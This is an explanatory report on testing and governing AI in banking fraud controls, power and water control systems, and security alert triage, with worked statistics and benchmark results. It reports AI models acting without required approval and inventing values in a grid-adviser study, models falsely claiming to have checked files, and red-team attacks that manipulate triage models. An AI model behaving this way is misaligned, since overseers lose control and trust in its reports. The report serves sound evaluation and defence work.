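These gaps affect published figures too. In its *Annual Fraud Report 2025*, UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, put losses from unauthorised fraud in 2024 at about £722 million and reported that its members had prevented another £1.45 billion, or about two-thirds of the total by value. But the banks themselves judged which of the payments they stopped were fraudulent, and any genuine payment among them makes the result look better. The calculation covers all the banks' controls, with or without AI, and leaves out scams in which a criminal persuades the customer to send the money. It also doesn't give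 the share of genuine customers whom the banks blocked by mistake.

### What went wrong at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The fault was in ordinary rule-based software, not AI, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, described it in a 2013 order.

A technician had installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that Knight used to send orders to the market. On the eighth, a setting meant for the new code switched on a function that Knight had stopped using years earlier. This function no longer stopped when it had bought or sold enough shares. While handling 212 customer orders, it sent millions of orders of its own, which produced more than four million trades.

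Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed those messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which gave those servers the same fault. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account in which the unwanted shares were accumulating, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the trading.

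The Knight case is good evidence for automatic limits that work independently of the trading program. A limit on Knight's total position could have halted the orders before anyone understood the fault. Instead, staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading. American rules already required such controls, and Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges. European rules now require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades, so firms also need a plan for the shares they already hold.

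### Trading systems that react to each other

Knight's loss came from a fault at one firm. Trading systems can also do damage when every program works as intended, because each reacts to price changes caused by the others.

Suppose a 1% fall in a share's price leads one firm's model to sell enough to push the price down another 0.15%. If *n* firms do the same, the total fall is 1% / (1 − 0.15*n*). With four firms it is 2.5%, and with six it is 10%. With seven, the formula no longer applies, because each round of selling is larger than the last. In a real market other investors would eventually buy, but they may need minutes to decide, while the selling takes seconds. A firm that tested its own model alone would see only the harmless 0.15% fall.

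It is unclear whether language models would make such spirals more likely. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), the Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee used language models to repeat classic laboratory experiments on herding, in which each trader gets a private clue about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did. The models relied mostly on their own clues and followed the crowd less than people had. Instructions to maximise profit could still lead them to herd when following the crowd was the best strategy.

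That is mildly reassuring, but the experiment was much calmer than a market in trouble. It also gave each trader different information, whereas real trading agents may read the same news at the same moment. If they run on the same model, they could all decide to sell without copying each other.

### When many firms use the same model

Three suppliers accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms reported in the 2024 British survey, according to CMS's *BoE/FCA*. The European Central Bank warned in November 2026 that a small group of suppliers could expose banks and asset managers to shared risks. Its researchers found that this could happen even when the institutions use AI for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

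Central banks worry about shared models more than a single bank might. Suppose ten banks use separate fraud models, and each model independently has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given month. There is about a 10% chance that at least one bank has a failure, but almost no chance that all ten do. If they share one model, there is a 1% chance that all ten fail together. Each bank faces the same 1% risk either way, so its own validation gives it no reason to prefer a separate model. The shared failure is much worse for customers, because they can't turn to another bank.

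One large supplier might be more careful than ten small ones, in which case failures would be rarer, though each would affect more firms. Firms that use different models could also fail together, a risk that members of the AI Consortium, a group of firms and experts chaired by the Bank of England and the FCA, discussed in February 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record their view that speed, autonomy and shared weak points could cause such linked failures.

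Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks to the world's financial system, raised similar concerns in August. He urged firms and suppliers to prepare for disruption at several institutions at once, or in technology they share (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). His letter was mainly about cyberattacks, so it is weaker evidence that trading models might all make the same mistake.

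### How banks are supposed to check a model

Banks have long managed the risk of model errors through a practice called model risk management. In April 2026, American regulators issued new guidance on it, replacing their 2011 guidance and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), people independent of a model's developers should examine its design, data and tests, usually before the bank first uses it. These reviewers need enough expertise to find faults and enough authority to get them fixed.

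The bank should then compare the model's predictions with what happened, and adjust or rebuild the model if the errors exceed a set limit. For fraud, late and incomplete labels limit the reliability of this comparison. A bank that urgently needs a model before validation is complete should consider restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The regulators also point out that an accurate model can be dangerous if someone uses it for the wrong purpose.

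The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025) reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had already decided to stop faulting smaller banks solely for how often or how widely they validate models.

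The guidance also excludes simple rule-based software, as well as generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. If a statistical model scores a payment, a fixed rule holds it and a language-model agent releases it, the guidance covers only the scoring, even though the agent makes the final decision to send the money. The guidance probably wouldn't have covered Knight's order software either. Banks are still supposed to control these excluded tools through their general risk management.

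In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for generative AI and agents. They are to judge a system mainly by what it can do and how much harm it could cause, so a simple agent that can start payments may need stricter control than an advanced model that drafts internal documents. Examiners will probably pay closer attention to systems that release fraud holds, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. The framework creates no new duties for banks. American regulators also plan to ask for public comments on these technologies, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

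Britain relies on rules that apply to any technology, including the Bank of England's 2023 principles for model risk. The FCA proposes no new rules for AI, as National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* explains. But the FCA expects firms to stress-test their systems, keep a fallback and know how far they depend on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Firms will also have to report significant AI failures and near misses.

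The European Union's AI Act classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk but exempts fraud detection from that category. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act covers financial firms' dependence on technology suppliers. Mondaq's *The FSB’s Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption* finds that the Financial Stability Board's (FSB's) 12 voluntary practices for AI fit well with both laws. The FSB's June draft proposed human approval for an AI agent's transactions above a set amount, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026). The limit would also need to cover the agent's total payments, since several small payments could otherwise exceed it without approval.

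### Validating a model that the supplier can change

Periodic validation suits a fraud model that a bank builds itself and leaves unchanged between releases. Criminals will still adapt to it, but the bank knows that the model it is using is the one it tested. With a supplier's model, a bank might finish its annual validation in January and receive an update in March. For the next ten months, its validation report would describe a model it no longer uses.

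Members of the AI Consortium said that firms have little control over such updates, which often come at short notice. Existing suppliers can also add AI features or replace an underlying model without changing the bank's contract. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* advises banks to address this risk with specific contract terms on notice and liability.

The OCC accepts that validation at a single point in time may be insufficient for these systems, as Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports. Its framework allows the frequency of checks to vary with how quickly a model changes and how much its answers vary between runs, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.)

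In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants from banks and insurers argued that the traditional effort to understand a model's inner workings could not continue in its present form. They preferred more testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do. These firms would save money if regulators asked for less explanation, but their argument is reasonable because a bank can't inspect a model that its supplier keeps private, and an explanation of last month's version may not apply to this month's.

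Even with closer monitoring of losses, a bank might not learn that an update had made an agent release more fraudulent payments until customers complained weeks later. Running the agent daily on a fixed test set, as suggested earlier for alerts, would reveal the change sooner and give the bank a reason to suspend the agent's authority and validate it again. The set could consist of old payments whose outcomes the bank knows. Old payments can't show how well the agent handles a new scam, so the bank would still need to monitor its losses.

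The bank can also change the system. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that an agent's behaviour can change when it receives new tools or instructions. If in January an agent could only recommend releasing a payment, and by June it has permission to release it, the bank needs to validate the agent again even if the supplier has changed nothing.

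## Power, water and other industrial control systems

A utility can't undo a blackout or a burst water main the way a bank can often repay a customer after a mistake. Operational technology (OT) means the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and circuit breakers. Most of these computers work in control loops. In a water tank, for example, a sensor measures the level, and a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, compares it with a target and opens or closes a valve. The sensor then measures the new level, and the cycle repeats. In a power grid, the controller may open a breaker to cut off an overloaded line.

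A loop can go wrong while appearing to work. If a fault or an attacker's change to the signal makes the sensor's reading half a metre too low, the controller overfills the tank by that amount while the operator's screen shows the level on target. Software that monitors only that sensor will detect nothing unusual, so the waterworks software described earlier also uses the pumps' flow.

### Where AI enters the loop

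AI mostly monitors these loops or advises the people who run them. Anomaly detectors learn how the readings normally move together and raise an alarm when they stop doing so. Forecasting models predict demand or warn that a machine will soon need repair, and other systems recommend actions to operators. Direct control is less common, but some newer PLCs run small pre-trained models that balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other American and foreign agencies. The guidance places language models mainly in the business network, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

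Errors can do more harm here than in an office network because the response itself can cause damage. Isolating a healthy laptop interrupts one person's work, but closing a large valve too quickly can send a pressure surge through a pipe and burst it. Suppose an unnecessary shutdown costs £200,000 and letting an attack continue costs an extra £1 million. By the cost rule used earlier for alerts, shutting down makes sense only if the chance of an attack is above 17%. Sending an engineer to look, at £200 a visit, makes sense above 0.02%. A detector may therefore be accurate enough to justify a visit but far too inaccurate to justify a shutdown.

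The data is also worse. Plants keep equipment for decades, and CISA notes that older devices often lack standard data formats and computing power. Many record little beyond their measurements. Developers also have few real attacks to learn from. Hammer reports in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, a newsletter that summarises official records, that no cyberattack has blacked out the American grid or delivered contaminated water to an American tap. Developers therefore usually train detectors on data from normal operation and stage attacks on a test bed.

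### Scoring detectors on a water-treatment test bed

The best-known test bed is Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working plant that researchers in Singapore built for security experiments. It records 51 signals every second. *Beyond Sharing* (2023) lists 449,919 moments in the test data, about 12% of them during attacks.

Attacks take up about 12% of the SWaT test data, a larger share of the time than in any real plant. If a detector flags 80% of the attack seconds in that data, and 90% of the seconds it flags are real attacks, it must also flag about 1.2% of the normal seconds. At that rate, a plant with no attacks would have about 17 minutes of false alarms a day.

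Researchers usually summarise such results with the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) and runs from 0 to 1. Many also apply point adjustment, a rule that counts every moment of an attack as detected if the detector flags at least one. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) gives a sensible reason for the rule, arguing that in a real plant it matters whether the detector detected the problem, not how many times its score crossed the threshold.

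Suppose a recording lasts 10,000 seconds and contains one attack of 1,000 seconds. A detector that flags 1% of all seconds at random will flag about 10 during the attack and 90 outside it, so only 10% of its flags are correct. Point adjustment counts all 1,000 attack seconds as detected but does not change the 90 false flags, so precision rises to 92% and recall to 100%. The table compares this detector with two that raise no false alarms.

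| Detector | Ordinary F1 | F1 with point adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Flags 1% of seconds at random | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Flags only the first 300 seconds of the attack | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Flags only the last 300 seconds of the attack | 0.46 | 1.00 |

The random detector uses no information about the plant and would interrupt the operator about every 100 seconds, yet its adjusted score is nearly perfect. Ordinary F1 errs in the other direction, giving a mediocre score to a detector that raises the alarm immediately and has no false alarms.

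The effect is just as large on real benchmarks. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) included a detector that gave every moment a random score. With point adjustment, this detector beat the study's best method on SWaT and on WADI, a related test bed for water distribution. On WADI, the random detector scored 0.96 while flagging only 0.17% of moments. *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) cites a 2022 study by Kim and colleagues in which random scores got the highest adjusted F1 on most benchmarks and the lowest ordinary F1. Point adjustment also raises the scores of detectors with some skill. In an example in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), it raises F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 without changing the detector's output.

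Neither score in the table is higher when a detector raises the alarm earlier. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) proves this for recall under point adjustment, using pairs of detectors that flag the same attack at different times and get the same score. Timing can matter a great deal in a plant. In January 2024, attackers made a water tank in Muleshoe, Texas, overflow for 30 to 45 minutes, according to Hammer, and an alarm in the last minute would have counted as much as one in the first.

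### Stricter scores

*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes two fixes for point adjustment. The first gives a detector credit only if it flags a minimum share of the attack. With a minimum of 20%, the random detector in the example gets no credit, because it flags about 1% of the attack. The second gives credit only if the first flag comes within a time limit. With a limit of 60 seconds, the detector that flags only the end of the attack gets no credit, but the random detector still has a 45% chance of full credit, so a plant would want both rules.

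*RATFM* (2025) leaves out point adjustment because it often produces unrealistically high recall. *Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (2024) calls point adjustment flawed but still reports results with it for completeness.

In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested whether random detectors could also do well on the replacement scores. On six benchmarks, a single random attempt rarely came within 10% of the best real detector. It did so on at most 2% of the data series under scores based on precision and recall or the minimum-share rule, and on at most 11% under affiliation-F1, which is based on how close in time alarms are to attacks.

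The results changed when Lyu reported the best of several random attempts. Under affiliation-F1, three attempts were enough to come that close on a quarter of the series, and 41 were enough on 98%. Under AUC-related scores, it took about ten attempts to reach a quarter. Scores based on precision and recall hardly changed, except on one benchmark. A research team that tries dozens of settings and publishes the best result gets a similar advantage, so readers need to know how many settings it tried. The study is a preprint by one author, and its six benchmarks did not include SWaT.

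### Language models as advisers to grid operators

Recent tests of language models in this field mostly involve power grids, where a simulator can check the models' advice. The models do much better when they can use the simulator themselves. *VeraGrid-Agent* (2026) tested four models on 150 multiple-choice questions about local power networks, first on their own and then with a program that solves the network's equations.

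*RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a harder task. Engineers use a power-flow calculation to find the voltages and flows in a grid, but sometimes it finds no solution because the grid cannot maintain its voltage. The models had to adjust generators, transformers and other equipment until a solution existed. In one version, they listed all their changes in advance. In the other, they could try each change on a copy of the grid before committing to it. The table gives some of the results. Those from *RestoreBench* cover 46 cases on a grid with 89 connection points (buses).

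| Test | Model | Correct without a simulator | Correct with a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VeraGrid-Agent* | Gemini 3 Flash | 49% | 100% |
| *VeraGrid-Agent* | Composer 2.5 | 45% | 97% |
| Mansutti and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 100% |
| Mansutti and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 48% | 100% |
| Mansutti and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2 | 30% | 63% |

The simulator let the models catch many of their own mistakes before acting, but the perfect scores come with caveats. Mansutti and colleagues ran each case once, and 46 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%. They chose only cases with a known solution within ten changes. They also reported voltage limits separately instead of including them in the definition of success, so a "solved" case could still have voltages an operator would not accept.

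A simulator helps less when the model has to decide what to simulate. In *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026), agents had to find the 20 most damaging of 1,035 possible double outages, in which two parts of a grid fail together, but could simulate only 80. GPT-5.5 found 30% of the worst 20 on average, while a simple rule that checked the most heavily loaded pairs first found 52%. GPT-5.5 had a tool that ranked the pairs the same way, so it could have matched the rule by simulating the top 80. The triage agents described earlier had a similar weakness, since they could run good searches but often chose poor ones.

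The paper uses "false-safe" for a claim that a dangerous grid state is secure when no valid calculation supports it. For a grid operator, this error is equivalent to wrongly closing an alert.

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes the closest test to control-room work. The researchers built an adviser on a simulated copy of the Greek transmission grid and gave it 118 tasks, five times each, including retrieving measurements, simulating power flows and proposing actions for approval. Mistral-Nemo, a small open model, chose the tools. A separate program ran them, inserted the numbers into the answers and held any action with side effects until someone approved it.

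The adviser succeeded in 93.7% of the 590 runs. Five answers needed a person to judge them, and 32 runs failed. In 11 of the failures, the model chose the wrong tool or gave it the wrong settings, and in seven it listed the tables it had searched instead of the names it had found in them. Three times it proposed an action on one power line when the operator had asked for two.

The surrounding program could not correct these mistakes because it checked whether an action had approval and whether a number came from a real calculation, not whether the action or number was what the operator wanted. It did hold the three incomplete proposals for approval, but a script played the operator and approved them. The test therefore can't show whether a person would have noticed the missing line, and automation bias is a reason to doubt that they would.

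The same model did much worse without the program. In a comparison of 354 runs, it carried out all 45 actions that should have waited for approval, which is expected because nothing was left to stop it. It also made up values in all 30 runs where data was missing.

Evidence for other kinds of plant is thinner. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes GPT-4o guiding the start-up of a reactor test bed, with advice such as raising power in steps of 5% and waiting 30 seconds between them. The advice was specific, but one scenario is not enough to estimate an error rate.

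### What the joint guidance asks of operators

The agencies behind the December 2025 guidance take a firm view of language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They give two reasons: AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone, and these models can invent plausible but false information. The guidance is voluntary. On the three matters most relevant to reliability, CISA and its partners recommend the following:

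- **Human control.** Operators should limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. Where AI does change control settings, safety limits or readings from other sensors should trigger human intervention, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it.
- **Fallback.** Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be before they switch, and plan how to bypass or replace it.
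- **Testing.** Tests should begin on equipment built for testing, then move to realistic systems outside production, including real hardware. Only after that should the AI go into the live plant for further tests.

Staff can fall back on manual control only if they still know how to use it. Hammer recounts that when attackers took over a controller at a water station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in 2023, the operators disconnected it and ran the station by hand. The agencies warn that heavy use of AI may weaken this skill. They want staff to practise checking the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

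The agencies also tell operators to learn how often a system misses real events and raises false alarms, and to compare the false alarms with the base rate. But their worked example, a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, doesn't do this. It sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but requires only that false alarms be "rare" and failure detection "reliable". An operator could meet both targets with a model that occasionally misses a catastrophic failure.

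### The EU's AI Act

European law will make some of this compulsory. The AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Developers of such systems must meet standards for accuracy and robustness, and design them so that a person can oversee and stop them. A model that monitors water pressure to prevent a burst could count as high-risk. The Act's preamble excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity, so a detector that only looks for intruders probably would not count.

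These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as pressure equipment.

### Incidents so far

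Recent reports of AI in attacks on utilities describe its use by the attackers. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that intruders used Claude and GPT models to look for a route from a Monterrey water utility's office network to its control systems, during a campaign against Mexican government bodies in 2025 and 2026. The attempt failed, and the security firm Dragos found no evidence that the intruders had compromised the plant's controls. SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* reports that five American agencies warned of AI-assisted attacks on Siemens PLCs in August 2026. A security executive quoted there says the attackers disguised their scripts as legitimate monitoring tools, which could also mislead a detector.

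None of these reports attributes an outage or accident to a utility's own AI, and no well-documented case has come to light. This is only weak evidence that such failures are rare, because a utility may record them as ordinary equipment faults. If a model misses a failing pump, for example, the pump still breaks for a mechanical reason.

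## Testing before deployment

Incident records rarely show whether an AI system caused a failure, so an operator has to look for the system's mistakes before relying on it. A security operations centre that wants an agent to triage its alerts could do this in seven steps, starting with a written decision and ending with a trial on live alerts. It needs all seven because each step misses some kinds of failure.

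### Decide what counts as passing

The operator first writes down what the agent may decide, in terms specific enough to test, such as "close reported emails without review" rather than "triage our alerts". The operator then estimates the cost of a missed attack and of a needless escalation, and uses the cost rule described earlier to set limits on both errors. A SOC with 10,000 alerts a day might require the agent to miss fewer than 1% of attacks and escalate at most 200 harmless alerts a day.

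This step can show that a decision shouldn't be automated, for instance because a single miss would be intolerable, but it can't show how well the agent performs. The team should set the limits before it sees any results, or it may accept whatever the agent scored.

### How many attacks a test needs

To support a claim, at 95% confidence, that it misses less than 1% of attacks, an agent has to catch every attack in a test of about 300. If its true miss rate is *q*, its chance of catching all *n* independent attacks in a test is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *q* ≈ 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three. An agent that misses none of 30 attacks could therefore still have a miss rate of about 10%.

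With one miss, the same claim requires about 475 attacks, and with two, about 630. Even an agent with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would catch every attack in a 300-attack test only 22% of the time. The team should therefore plan for more than 300 attacks and decide beforehand how many misses to allow.

A small test can make a model look more reliable than it is. Gemini 4 lost no attacks in the first test of Canale's recommended system, but only 25 attacks depended on its verdicts. A model that loses 11% of attacks would lose none of 25 one time in twenty, so the four attacks Gemini 4 lost in the next test are not very surprising.

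When a test does include misses, the operator can calculate a range for the true rate. Tsegai and colleagues use the Wilson interval. If *p* is the share of attacks missed and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The agent system AIDA missed 7 of 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. The formula puts its true miss rate at 3.9% plus or minus 2.4 points, or roughly 1.5% to 6.3%. Small samples give much wider ranges. In the smaller of Jajodia and colleagues' two alert sets, GPT-5 missed one attack out of five, so its true miss rate could be anywhere from 4% to 62%. The other three models they tested on that set, including the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, also missed one each.

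### Why alerts from one attack do not count separately

The range of 1.5% to 6.3% is valid only if the 225 alerts are independent cases, but they all came from one attack campaign. One scan for hidden web pages produced 126 of them. An agent that recognises the first of these alerts will probably recognise most of the others, so the later ones add little evidence. AIDA's errors were clustered by scan. It missed all three alerts from a scan for network services but very few from web scans.

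Statisticians adjust for such clusters with a design effect. If each attack produces *m* alerts, and ρ is the correlation between the agent's errors on alerts from the same attack, then *n* alerts are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If a test has 30 attacks with ten alerts each, and ρ is 0.5, the 300 alerts are equivalent to only about 55 independent ones. A result with no misses then supports an upper bound of 5.5% on the miss rate, rather than the 1% that 300 independent alerts would support.

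A test with no misses gives no way to measure ρ, so it is safer to count attacks. The main ALERT-BENCH sample contains one attack, which AIDA caught. That result is compatible with a miss rate as high as 95%. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because the rule of three is inaccurate for samples this small.) AIDA's 3.1% describes how it handled one campaign and is very weak evidence of how many others it would miss entirely.

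The same problem can affect attacks that the SOC stages itself. Running one script 300 times with different addresses is much closer to testing one case than to testing 300.

### Replay past alerts

The next step is to give the agent the organisation's own past alerts, with the logs as they stood at the time, and compare its verdicts with the known outcomes. This shows how the agent handles local activity such as nightly backups and unusual maintenance scripts. A SOC has plenty of harmless alerts, so it can measure false alarms fairly precisely. If an agent escalates 200 of 10,000 harmless alerts, its measured false-alarm rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 2.3% if the alerts are independent.

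When the team tests the agent on past alerts, it has to hide from the agent anything that people learned after each alert. An old ticket may contain the analyst's conclusion, and a reputation service may now list an internet address that nobody suspected on the day of the attack. If the team also uses past alerts to adjust the agent, it should use older ones for that and keep the most recent for the test.

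Replay can't reveal attacks that the original analysts missed, because the records list them as harmless. If the agent catches one, the test will count it as a false alarm. Someone should therefore review closed alerts again if the agent escalates them.

A SOC choosing between two products should run both on the same alerts and focus on the ones where they disagree, so that alerts that are hard for every system don't obscure the difference. In ALERT-BENCH, AIDA caught 86 attack alerts that the simpler Direct-Prompt approach missed, and missed only two that Direct-Prompt caught. Tsegai and colleagues used McNemar's test, which calculates how likely such an uneven split would be if the two were equally good.

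### Stage attacks, including new kinds

Few organisations have hundreds of past attacks to replay, but staff or contractors can create more test cases by carrying out harmless versions of real attack techniques on the organisation's network. The team should withhold some attack types from whoever tunes the agent and report those results separately, because Canale's systems did far worse on held-out types.

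Staged attacks can be too easy to recognise if they all use the same test account or begin on Tuesday afternoons. Canale checked the simulation for such giveaways by measuring how well each kind of information separated attacks from normal events. Identifiers did no better than chance (AUC 0.50). The format of the logs scored 0.61, their timing 0.63, and the content of the events, which a detector should rely on, 0.72. An operator can run a similar check before trusting a high detection rate.

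This step reveals attacks that the agent wrongly closes and attacks that never raise an alert. It can't reveal weaknesses to attacks nobody on the test team has thought of. Even a held-out attack type is new only to the system and the people who tuned it.

### Remove logs, break tools and repeat

Logs go missing in real networks, so the team should switch off one data source at a time and rerun the attacks. When Canale removed the logs of what programs do while running on servers, recall for the method that weights signals by rarity fell from 72% to 28%. Removing the performance-monitoring logs, which were 14% of all events, made no measurable difference. Without the device inventory, false alarms rose by 64% because the system could no longer link a laptop and an account to the same person.

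The team should also make the agent's tools time out, return errors, and return incomplete results with no warning that anything is missing. The agent passes if it reports that it couldn't finish, and fails if it closes the alert because it found nothing. These tests show which logs and tools the agent depends on, but they can't cover every combination of partial failures that might occur in use.

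Each case also needs several runs, because an agent's verdict can change even when the case and setup stay the same. If an agent closes a particular attack one time in ten, three runs have only a 27% chance of revealing it, while 22 runs have a 90% chance. Jajodia and colleagues ran each investigation three times with two of their models and found that GPT-4o's results varied more on harder tasks. A team with limited time could therefore repeat the attacks and borderline alerts more often than the routine ones. Repetition can't reveal that a consistent answer is wrong, and ten runs of 30 attacks still test the agent on only 30 attacks.

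### Let testers adapt

A real attacker who fails once may change their approach, so testers should be able to do the same. In Canale's test of false explanations, the attacker was a language model that was given only the triage model's verdict before each new attempt. With one attempt per attack, the test would have missed more than half of the failures that eight attempts revealed in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

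Fixing the number of attempts testers get makes results comparable, since almost any system might fail if attempts were unlimited. The team should also decide what testers can see. Showing them the verdict makes the test stricter, because an outside attacker rarely knows whether an analyst has closed an alert.

This step reveals manipulation that a fixed list of tricks would miss, but it can't show that the system would withstand a more skilled attacker. Canale's attacker was a small model with a limited budget. It tried to hide seven attacks from the recommended system and failed each time, but with so few attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 35%.

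### Run it silently beside analysts

In shadow mode, the agent judges live alerts while analysts handle them as usual. The analysts should not see its verdicts, or they may start to agree with them. Someone then reviews the alerts on which the agent and the analysts disagreed. Testing on live alerts can also reveal problems that are easy to miss in old data, such as logs that arrive late, newly installed software, and a queue that grows faster than the agent can process it.

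Shadow mode can't reveal attacks that both the agent and the analysts missed. It also can't show how analysts will behave once they see the agent's advice. Testing that requires an experiment with planted errors, like Bono's trial at Microsoft.

A silent trial will rarely include enough real attacks to measure the miss rate. At two attacks a week, a SOC would need almost three years to collect 300. Rechecking a random sample of the alerts the agent closed is also impractical. In the earlier cost example, closing an alert made sense only if the chance of an attack was below one in 20,000. To show that the closed alerts met that standard on average, staff would have to recheck about 60,000 of them without finding an attack. Continuing to stage attacks during the silent trial is much quicker.

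### What public security tests measure

Published benchmarks are much cheaper than such a test, but most measure something else. *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, from the research arm of the security vendor SentinelOne, SentinelLABS, reviews several of them. The table summarises its account of three, with scores from models that are now old.

| Benchmark | What the model receives | What it has to do | Results |
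|---|---|---|---|
| ExCyTIn-Bench (Microsoft) | 57 tables of logs from one fictional company, covering eight attacks | Search the logs and answer questions about an attack | Average score 0.249, best 0.368 |
| CyberSOCEval (Meta) | Records of malware running in a sandbox, and 45 reports on threats | Choose every correct option in multiple-choice questions | Malware: from the teens to the high 20s in per cent. Reports: about 43–53% |
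| CTIBench (Rochester Institute of Technology) | Descriptions of software flaws, and threat reports | Answer exam-style questions, rate the severity of flaws and identify attackers | Systematic errors in rating severity |

The CyberSOCEval scores are far better than guessing, which would give about 0.6% on malware and 1.7% on the reports. But a model can do well without having to decide whether an alert deserves an analyst's time. SentinelLABS mainly objects that someone has already chosen the question and, in two of the benchmarks, the evidence too. In a SOC, choosing these is often the hardest part of the work. ExCyTIn-Bench makes the model search for evidence and gives partial credit for correct intermediate steps, but it still uses a set question about a known attack.

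SentinelLABS also points out that none of these tests measures how quickly a team detects or contains an attack. No test of a model alone could, because those times also depend on staffing and procedures. Of the three benchmarks, only ExCyTIn-Bench used a language model to grade answers. SentinelLABS's detailed review says that CyberSOCEval and CTIBench used language models to write questions, so its summary seems to overstate the problem when it says that all the benchmarks use language models to evaluate other models.

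Answers to a public test may also be in a model's training data. Jajodia and colleagues reworded their scenarios and removed names to reduce this risk, then tested some models on challenges published after the models were trained. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 71% on the benchmark and 60% on the newer challenges, while GPT-4o fell from 58% to 37%. Claude still scored higher, which the researchers take as a sign that leaked answers had little effect. The lower scores could mean that the new challenges were harder, or that some answers had leaked. Testing on a SOC's private alerts largely avoids the risk of leaked answers.

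### Recording what the agent does

Elastic, which also sells security products, uses a method closer to the test an operator needs. In a live copy of its own software, it stages an intrusion in which a legitimate-looking program loads a malicious file. Each model controls the same agent, with the same tools and data, and answers 21 requests, three for each of seven kinds of work. The requests range from clear instructions to vague or slightly misleading ones.

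When Elastic tests a model, it records every tool call, including the settings the model chose and the result it got. These records can reveal when a model claims to have checked a file but never did. An answer with such a false claim can score at most 6 out of 10, even if it is otherwise correct. The judges see labels such as "Model A" instead of the models' names, so a famous name can't influence the score. Elastic also runs any automated procedure a model writes to see whether it works.

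An operator could copy most of Elastic's test, with a few changes. All 21 requests concern the same real intrusion, so the test would barely penalise a model that calls everything malicious. It needs harmless cases as well. Elastic reports crashes separately and leaves them out of the quality score, which is useful for comparing models, but a SOC should count a crash as a failure if it leaves an alert unread.

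Elastic gives the malicious file the digital fingerprint of a standard harmless file that antivirus programs deliberately flag, so that the lookup always returns the same result. A model that recognised the fingerprint could therefore be marked wrong for correctly calling the file a harmless test.

Elastic found that the ranking of models changes with the task. A model that is good at searching for intruders may be mediocre at carrying out the steps of a response in the right order, so a SOC should test the model on the job it will do.

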